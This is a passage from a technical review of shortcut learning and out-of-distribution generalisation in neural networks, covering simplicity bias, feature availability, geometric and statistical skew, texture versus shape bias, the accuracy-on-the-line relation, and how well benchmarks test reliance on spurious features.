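They found the same behaviour in four standard image networks. Each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The networks classified the images perfectly, and replacing the vehicles at random did not affect their outputs. One of the networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

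These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, so they used data where the features were obvious. It is hard to count the pieces of the decision boundary needed to classify a photograph of a bird by the bird's shape.

### How predictive a feature is, and how available

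A feature can also be easy to use because it is large or repeated across the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In their synthetic data, the input is

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where z_s is the shortcut, z_c is the intended ("core") feature, w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c set the size of each feature. Increasing α_s adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would not change its predictions.

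When both features were 90% predictive, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Linear models were nearly unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied on a shortcut ten times as large as the input that determined the label. The difference probably comes from memorisation. Puli and colleagues' data had hundreds of noise inputs that the classifier could use to fit the exceptions to the shortcut, whereas Hermann and colleagues' inputs varied in only two directions.

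Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer. If feature i has size a_i and predictivity ρ_i, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a_i μ_i, where μ_i is the point below which a fraction ρ_i of a standard normal distribution lies. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature dominates once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. A feature that is only 60% predictive would have to be about five times as large as the 90% feature to dominate it. The rule relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias.

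In images, a feature's size can be the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object, even when that object's colour was less predictive. They then trained it on Waterbirds images in which the bird was 99% predictive, and varied how well the background predicted the label. The network relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

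A pattern that covers the whole image can affect what a network learns even if it is very rare in the training set. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of at least 50,000 images. When the pattern was strong random noise across the image, the networks learned to associate it with the class from just one to three altered images. Noise patterns generally had a stronger effect than small, concentrated marks.

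Availability is harder to measure when researchers have not built the features themselves. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with the correlation between shortcut and label, so it does not fully separate availability from correlation. The measure also works poorly on Waterbirds. Most training images there show landbirds, so a network can gain accuracy early in training by guessing "landbird", and the measure can miss another shortcut that the network learns later.

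### Geometric skew

A network can rely on a spurious feature even if the intended feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study why this happens in deliberately easy tasks. The intended features determine the label, a linear boundary can separate the classes, and the spurious feature takes only two values in training and sometimes disagrees with the label. They find two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

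Geometric skew affects classifiers that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, as gradient descent on the usual loss tends to do in the long run. In a simple example, the classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the classifier's output must have the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every training image. The intended input has size 1 in most images but only 0.2 in a few hard ones, such as those with a half-hidden bird. The background input always has size 1, and its sign matches the label in the majority group but not in the minority group. A small minority group may contain no hard images.

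A classifier that uses only the intended input needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. With the background as well, weights of 1.67 and 0.67 are enough:

- hard image, matching background: 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1
- ordinary image, wrong background: 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

Using the background reduces the sum of squared weights from 25 to 3.2, so the classifier with the smallest weights uses it. This classifier misclassifies a hard image on the wrong background, where its output is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

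Real image data has a similar structure. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the weights needed to fit the images using the intended features grow with the number of images. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. Classifying most images by the spurious feature and using the intended features to correct the few it gets wrong therefore takes smaller weights than fitting every image with the intended features.

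Let r be the size (norm) of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data, using intended features only. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w_sp in the smallest-weight classifier satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background changes the output by at least 1.6. That is enough to misclassify any image whose output was 1. When r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and reversing the background does little harm.

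A network may use a spurious feature that nobody would notice. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, independently of the label. When they tinted all the test images green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between the two colour channels.

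### Statistical skew

Statistical skew arises because gradient descent learns the spurious correlation early and then takes a very long time to make its influence negligible. This can occur even when the smallest-weight classifier would ignore the spurious feature.

Suppose the intended input always equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the background equals y in a fraction p of the images and −y in the others. The classifier's output is w_inv x_inv + w_sp x_sp, and gradient descent minimises the exponential loss

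p·e^−(w_inv + w_sp) + (1 − p)·e^−(w_inv − w_sp).

At the start, both weights are zero, so every image has the same loss. The first update increases w_sp by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the increase in w_inv. For p = 0.9, the background therefore has 80% as much weight as the intended feature after this update.

With very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues' equations have an exact solution. After training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate),

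w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time t | w_inv | w_sp | w_sp / w_inv | Size of a misleading background input that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | above 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | above 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | above 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | above 12.1 |

The spurious weight never falls, but levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. It matters less over time only because the intended weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic in training time, because the gradients shrink with the loss. Reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to the intended weight to 0.01 would take a training time of about 10⁴⁸. With p = 0.5, the spurious weight would stay at zero.

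This classifier makes no errors on backgrounds of size 1, even when every background is wrong. It fails when the background input is stronger than in training or the intended input is weaker.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which a spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing copies ten to one. Repeating an image does not change the smallest-weight classifier, so the repetition introduced no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, on both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

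Giving minority images more weight can therefore remove statistical skew, but geometric skew would remain in a linear classifier trained for long enough. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers do not fail on the paper's easy tasks when both skews are absent. They expect other causes of failure in harder tasks and deep networks.

### Pretraining

Pretraining changes the weights from which training on the new task starts, so it can change which features are easy to use. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen with pairs of equally predictive features. Networks usually favoured the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from their internal activations before training.

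Scimeca and colleagues tested the effect of the starting weights more directly. They first trained ResNet-20 on images in which only one cue predicted the label, then randomly changed the weights and continued training on the ambiguous images. A network that had learned shape kept using it after small changes but moved towards colour after larger ones. Networks that had learned colour kept using it even after large changes. Pretraining can therefore make a network use a feature that it would not use if trained from random weights, but further training can undo this.

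Ordinary pretraining does not stop an available background from influencing a network. Hermann and colleagues found that the size and colour of the background in Waterbirds also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet. The effect of pretraining probably depends on which features were useful for the earlier task. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, for example, inherited gender stereotypes from pretraining.

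### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known claim about feature preference, that image networks classify by texture and people by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, they made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other CNNs.

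A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning an object's overall shape. One that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these images. ResNet-50 trained on them classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time in the conflict test, so its earlier preference for texture was not built into the architecture. It was also more accurate on most types of distorted images than ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs, though not on blurred ones.

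Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. In the conflict images, the borrowed texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it included colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think of shape. A network may also follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet still recognise objects well without texture.

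Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed them to reduce texture, or made them grey. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

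| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when shuffling broke up the parts of objects, although the texture remained. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. This is good evidence that texture alone is not enough for it, but the comparison between columns is less fair because, by their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that could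 confuse a network.

The comparison between the two versions of ResNet-50 avoids most of this problem, because both were tested on the same altered images. Modern training, with more varied image augmentation and longer schedules, more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Some of this gain may have come from augmentations that resemble the shuffling.

### Vision-language models and scale

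CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. Its image network has the same number of parameters as the ordinary ViT, so size does not explain the difference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that guidance from language made image networks rely less on texture and more on shape. It used another test in which shape and texture conflict. This test may share some flaws of the original, but they matter less when comparing networks on the same images.

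Models that answer questions about images also seem to favour shape by default. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could shift this preference towards texture or shape without much effect on accuracy. The wording of the prompt also influences which feature these models use.

A model can prefer shape in these tests without perceiving shape as people do. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both. The models apparently relied on identifying the kind of object shown.

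The evidence on scale is indirect. Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias in very wide networks, and Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the shortcut bias worse, but both used small networks and synthetic data. Muttenthaler and colleagues, cited by Burgert and colleagues, found that similarity to human judgements depends more on the training signal than on model size. None of these studies varied only the size of a large pretrained model and measured which features it used, so it is unclear whether scale itself changes which features a network prefers.

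### Whether a preference helps depends on the task

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images. It relied most on local shape for everyday photographs, depended more on colour for medical images, and relied most on texture for aerial and satellite images. The last result makes sense, since fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

A preference for shape should help with a waterbird photographed over land, but it may hurt where colour or texture defines the class. A training method that favours shape could therefore gain accuracy on DomainBed's sketches and paintings and lose it on aerial photographs. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by Lucieri and colleagues that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive for diagnosing skin lesions. A feature can also be both useful and risky within one task. Colour helps a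 network recognise tissue on a microscope slide, but it varies between hospitals because they stain their slides differently.

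## Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

If ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy, a radiology department could choose well among its networks without knowing which features they use. It would keep the network with the best validation score and expect it to do best at the fourth hospital too. This works very well on many benchmarks. On others, the network with the best ID score is a mediocre or even bad choice, and researchers disagree about how common such cases are.

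### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lie close to a straight line once both axes are rescaled.

The rescaling replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

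| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
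| Computer-generated images of objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models did worse on the out-of-distribution data, but by an amount that could be predicted from their in-distribution accuracy. Changing the hyperparameters of CIFAR-10 models, training them for longer, or using between 1% and 80% of the training images changed both accuracies, but the linear relationship between them stayed the same.

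A method that raises OOD accuracy by two points may therefore have improved the model in general without making it less sensitive to the change in the data. We can separate the two effects by checking whether the model lies above the line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, made this check for model size. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but their higher ID accuracy explained the improvement.

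Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, and for a version of the camera-trap dataset with a different ID split.

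Pretraining sometimes changes the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the usual line on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but a different one on the camera-trap photographs. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without any fine-tuning also followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. This suggests that training on the ID data causes part of the usual drop in accuracy.

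### Why the points form a line

A simple model with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, produces exactly this pattern. Suppose an input x has d components and equals μy plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its rescaled accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

Now suppose that in the new domain the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. Then

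Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 inputs. The last term is therefore nearly zero, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

The argument fails if the direction of the shift is related to θ. A spurious feature creates such a relation, because training puts weight on the feature and its correlation with the label then weakens or reverses in the new domain. The last term is then negative, and it is largest in magnitude for the models that rely most on the feature.

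How well in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy can depend on the covariance of the noise added to the images. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between the two accuracies was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the linear trend without assuming normal distributions. It assumes instead that a more accurate model gets right nearly everything a less accurate model gets right, and that each combination of right and wrong answers is about as common in the new data as in the old. Mania and Sra checked the first assumption for all pairs of 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the other wrong on fewer than 9% of images. In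 about three quarters of pairs, the figure was below 5%.

If both conditions hold, better models get right nearly everything that weaker models do, plus some further examples, and these add about as much to accuracy in the new domain. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the shift is as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. If each model gets right everything that the weaker ones do, the middle model's OOD accuracy can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Mania and Sra show that it can be 16 points from the line if the models make their errors independently.

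Waterbirds can violate the second condition while satisfying the first. The background predictor has 95% ID accuracy, and an imperfect bird recogniser might be right on 93% of images whatever the background. The recogniser is right and the background predictor wrong on 4.65% of images from the training mixture, but on 46.5% of images from the evenly split test set. The recogniser has lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, at 93% compared with 50%.

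### Five patterns in a plot of ID against OOD accuracy

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) looked for the line on a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, many from DomainBed and WILDS. They found a clear rising line for only some pairs and described three other patterns. Teney and colleagues add a fifth pattern, a falling line, and interpret all five.

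| Pattern | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, from clip art to sketches | The change is mild, and work on ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy |
| Vertical line | PACS, from sketches to photographs | The task is underspecified, since models with equal ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy |
| Horizontal line near zero | DomainNet, from infographics to quick drawings | The change is so severe that little of what the networks learn is of use |
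| No clear trend | Terra Incognita, from one camera location to another | The task is underspecified and also hard to learn, so ID accuracy varies too |
| Falling line | Camelyon17, from the training hospitals to a new one | There is a structural conflict, and higher OOD accuracy costs some ID accuracy |

A vertical line could appear simply because the ID test is too easy, so that good and bad networks all score close to 100%. Wenzel and colleagues reply that the same architectures should then do best OOD on every dataset, but the ranking they found looked largely random.

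They never saw a trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. Averaged over tasks, the architecture with the lowest ID error (DeiT, a vision transformer, at 10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error, 36.4%, and the one with the highest ID error (DenseNet, at 14.5%) had the highest OOD error, 44.3%. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they took on ID data, and tests on artificially corrupted images added little predictive power. They therefore advise practitioners to concentrate on ID accuracy, even though ID and OOD accuracy don't follow a line on some datasets.

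### Falling lines on real data

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies' choice of models had hidden cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. They started from the ten Camelyon17 networks whose 1,000 retrained versions had shown this trade-off. Those versions covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so the researchers repeated the retraining with a penalty that pushes classifiers to use different features. Each run produced 24 classifiers, for a total of 24,000.

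In the clearest plots, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls, so the classifier with the highest validation score is not the best one for the new hospital. The pattern is harder to see for some of the ten networks.

They then kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten networks together. The falling lines disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had observed. Much of the trade-off appears between shorter and longer training, so fixing the training length hides it. The ten networks also differ so much in OOD accuracy that pooling them can hide a trend within each one. Comparing many architectures does not necessarily help, because different architectures tend to prefer the same simple features.

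Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, using standard networks without the diversity penalty, and found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on four. In one, a small version of BERT sorts abstracts of research papers into 172 subject categories, and the OOD papers come from a different period. They used ERM and several well-known alternatives, ran each with ten seeds, and recorded ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, both between methods and within each method.

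The comparison between methods is weaker evidence of reliance on spurious features, because some methods change how often the model predicts each category. That change can lower accuracy on the old mix of papers and raise it on the new one, even if the model uses the same features of each abstract. The trade-off within a single method is harder to explain this way.

### How unusual are the reversals?

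Defenders of the line can point out that the Camelyon17 trend among ordinary classifiers covers a narrow range of ID accuracy, and that seeing it for some networks required enlarged plots. The wide, obvious trend came from linear classifiers on frozen features, trained with a penalty for resembling each other, which few practitioners would use. The trade-off also applies only to the models Teney and colleagues tried. Methods that use extra knowledge about the tissue slides have beaten their best results on both ID and OOD accuracy.

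Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) give some support to the view that reversals need special conditions. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious feature. In one version of the data, they also corrupted each training label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the corruption, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size kept from fitting all the corrupted labels.

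Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using input features that have nothing to do with the task. Each of these features may have little effect on ID accuracy, but if a new domain shifts many of them against the network's weights, the small effects add up and change its prediction. More data with the same rate of wrong labels gives the network more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

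A 50% corruption rate is extreme, and these experiments do not show that every reversal requires wrong labels. Teney and colleagues also found a falling line on Waterbirds, which has no added label noise. Nobody has a good estimate of how often falling lines occur in practice. A rising line can hide subsets of the test data where the relation reverses, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

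### Language models

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested models on computer code as OOD data and found that their ID loss predicted their loss on code better than geometric properties of their internal representations did. However, those properties are a fairly weak baseline, and the study measured next-word prediction rather than performance on a task where shortcuts are a known problem.

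In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied such a task. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence implies another, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and chance is 50%.

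| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OLMo2 has the higher in-distribution accuracy, but it scores 16 points lower on SciTail and 20 points higher on PAWS. Within the OPT family, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on the test. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.1% on SNLI and from 78.6% to 86.0% on MNLI, but stayed at chance on PAWS.

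Boglioni and colleagues then followed each model during fine-tuning and subtracted the OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy would predict at each point. If some general ability to generalise remained after this subtraction, a model that did better than predicted on one OOD test should also do so on the others. They found no consistent pattern, as two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pretraining.

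*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news articles, found that the ranking of two models reversed on articles from another source. On in-distribution data, DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.9993, against 0.9905 for a linear classifier. On articles from the other source, DistilBERT's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 61.3%, against 94.8% for the linear classifier. A researcher who had no labelled articles from the new source and chose by validation score would have picked DistilBERT.

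### Choosing a model by ID validation

Benchmark studies often choose hyperparameters by ID validation, as DomainBed's first selection rule does. When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, this rule discards the best OOD models before anyone tests them. Teney and colleagues criticise a study which concluded that modern architectures matter more than special training methods for OOD accuracy. The study kept only the models with the best ID validation scores, so it could not have found a method that improves OOD accuracy but loses some ID accuracy. They also discuss the Spawrious benchmark, whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Every method there had an ID accuracy of 98% to 99%, which leaves almost no range in which to see a correlation.

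Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, directly tested the effect of the selection rule using eight prediction tasks with up to about ten million training examples. The tasks use tables of numbers and categories to forecast things such as the weather, flight delays and cooking times. In most tasks, the test data come from a later period than the training data. The researchers tuned each model twice with the same training data, once using validation data from the training period and once using validation data from a later period, just before the test period.

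With small training sets, the two versions usually had similar OOD results. The choice began to matter at around a million examples. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, as the training set grew further, networks chosen by ID validation improved on ID data but got worse on the test period. Networks chosen by the later validation data generally kept improving on the test period or levelled off. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

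The networks and their tuning were ordinary, so the reversal did not depend on a diversity penalty or deliberately corrupted labels. The reversal also shows that a positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on a small dataset may not hold on a larger one. Model size accounted for part of the difference, because ID validation favoured larger networks as the data grew, while a network with about 100,000 parameters was enough for the best OOD results on most tasks.

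Rubachev and colleagues found a related problem in TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes the training examples as part of its input instead of adjusting its weights to them. They deliberately used outdated training data, such as flights from the pandemic months of 2020 to predict delays in 2024. Adding recent examples to the input improved the predictions. But as they added more old examples, performance on the test period eventually declined, even with the recent ones included.

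Validation data from another domain helps only if that domain resembles the target. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD datasets from the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts and found that ID validation was usually better than OOD validation for selecting models. Even so, the models selected by ID validation scored on average 9.26 points below the best test accuracy reached at any point in the same training runs.

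A department may also have unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital. Several methods estimate how models rank using only such data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them with 1,444 models on 29 OOD datasets. One method measures how often pairs of models agree. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ranking on ImageNet-V2, but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where following it would have been worse than choosing at random. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset on which models were scored on women who are ill, its correlation was −0.530, and only one of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

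## Whether a benchmark tests reliance on spurious features

A training method that stops a network from using spurious features can improve OOD accuracy only where those features mislead. If most of the training correlations still hold in the test data, the method discards useful information and ERM scores higher. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are misspecified in this way, and that this explains why ERM so often does best on them. On a well-specified benchmark, a predictor that uses only the intended features should beat one that also uses the spurious ones.

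### How far a correlation has to change

Three of the same researchers had stated the condition in a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

A small model shows how far is enough. Let the label y be +1 or −1 equally often, and let each input have two parts,

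x_int = y + noise

x_spu = m·y + γ·noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. In training, m = 1 and γ = 1, so both parts are equally informative and the best ID predictor takes the sign of their sum. Its accuracy in a new domain is Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + γ²)), where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A predictor that uses x_int alone scores Φ(1) = 84.1% everywhere. The benchmark is therefore well specified if

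(1 + m)/√(1 + γ²) < 1.

| Spurious feature in the test domain | m | γ | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Somewhat weaker | 0.6 | 1 | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Much weaker | 0.2 | 1 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| Twice as noisy | 1 | 2 | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

In the second row, the spurious signal is 40% weaker and ERM's accuracy has dropped by five points. A method that removed the feature perfectly would still score three points less than ERM, even though a researcher would reasonably call this shift harmful. With the noise unchanged, ignoring the feature gives higher accuracy than ERM only when m is below about 0.41.

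### Accuracy on the line as a warning sign

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a well-specified benchmark should not show accuracy on the line. For example, in the reversed case (m = −1), predictors that give the spurious part a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 relative to the intended part have ID accuracies of 84.1%, 91.0% and 92.1%, and OOD accuracies of 84.1%, 67.3% and 50.0%. Increasing the spurious weight raises ID accuracy but lowers OOD accuracy, so a plot of OOD against ID accuracy slopes down instead of up.

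This argument works only if the models differ in how much they use the spurious feature. Suppose instead that every model gives the intended and spurious features equal weight, and that the models differ only in how clearly they extract the intended feature, with signal strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Their ID accuracies are then 92.1%, 98.3% and 99.8%, and their OOD accuracies in the reversed domain are 50.0%, 76.0% and 92.1%. After rescaling, these points lie exactly on a rising line, even though every model relies on the reversed feature. Dropping that feature would lower the ID accuracy of the first two models and raise the OOD accuracy of all three.

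A rising line is therefore good evidence of a misspecified benchmark only if the models are varied enough. The absence of a line doesn't prove that the benchmark is well specified, since a dataset that is hard to learn can also scatter the points.

If the spurious feature is known and removable, we can again retrain without it, this time to see how much OOD accuracy improves. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports such a comparison on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, a network trained on grey copies reached 82.0% OOD accuracy and ERM reached 69.0%. With 2,000 images, they reached 93.0% and 90.0%. The gap shrank from 13 points to 3, which left a method less room to improve on ERM. Whether a benchmark can reveal a good method may therefore also depend on the size of its training set.

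### The audit of DomainBed and WILDS

Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, and they conclude that these datasets are misspecified. They recommend only the few that remain for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, reports that they also found harmful correlations in CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of toxic and harmless online comments.

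*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. Most reports that ERM is hard to beat come from datasets with covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the label depends on the whole input in the same way as before. The best possible predictor for the training domains is then also the best for the new domain, at least on inputs that training covered, so a special method has little to correct.

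Colored MNIST can penalise reliance on colour, but only when the domain with reversed colours is hidden. When DomainBed hides either of the other two domains, the training data includes the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label about half the time overall, and the best ID predictor uses the digit and scores 75%. When the reversed domain is hidden, the best ID predictor uses colour and scores 10%. The three-domain average is 53.3%, against 75% for a predictor that ignores colour, so averaging reduces a gap of 65 points to about 22.

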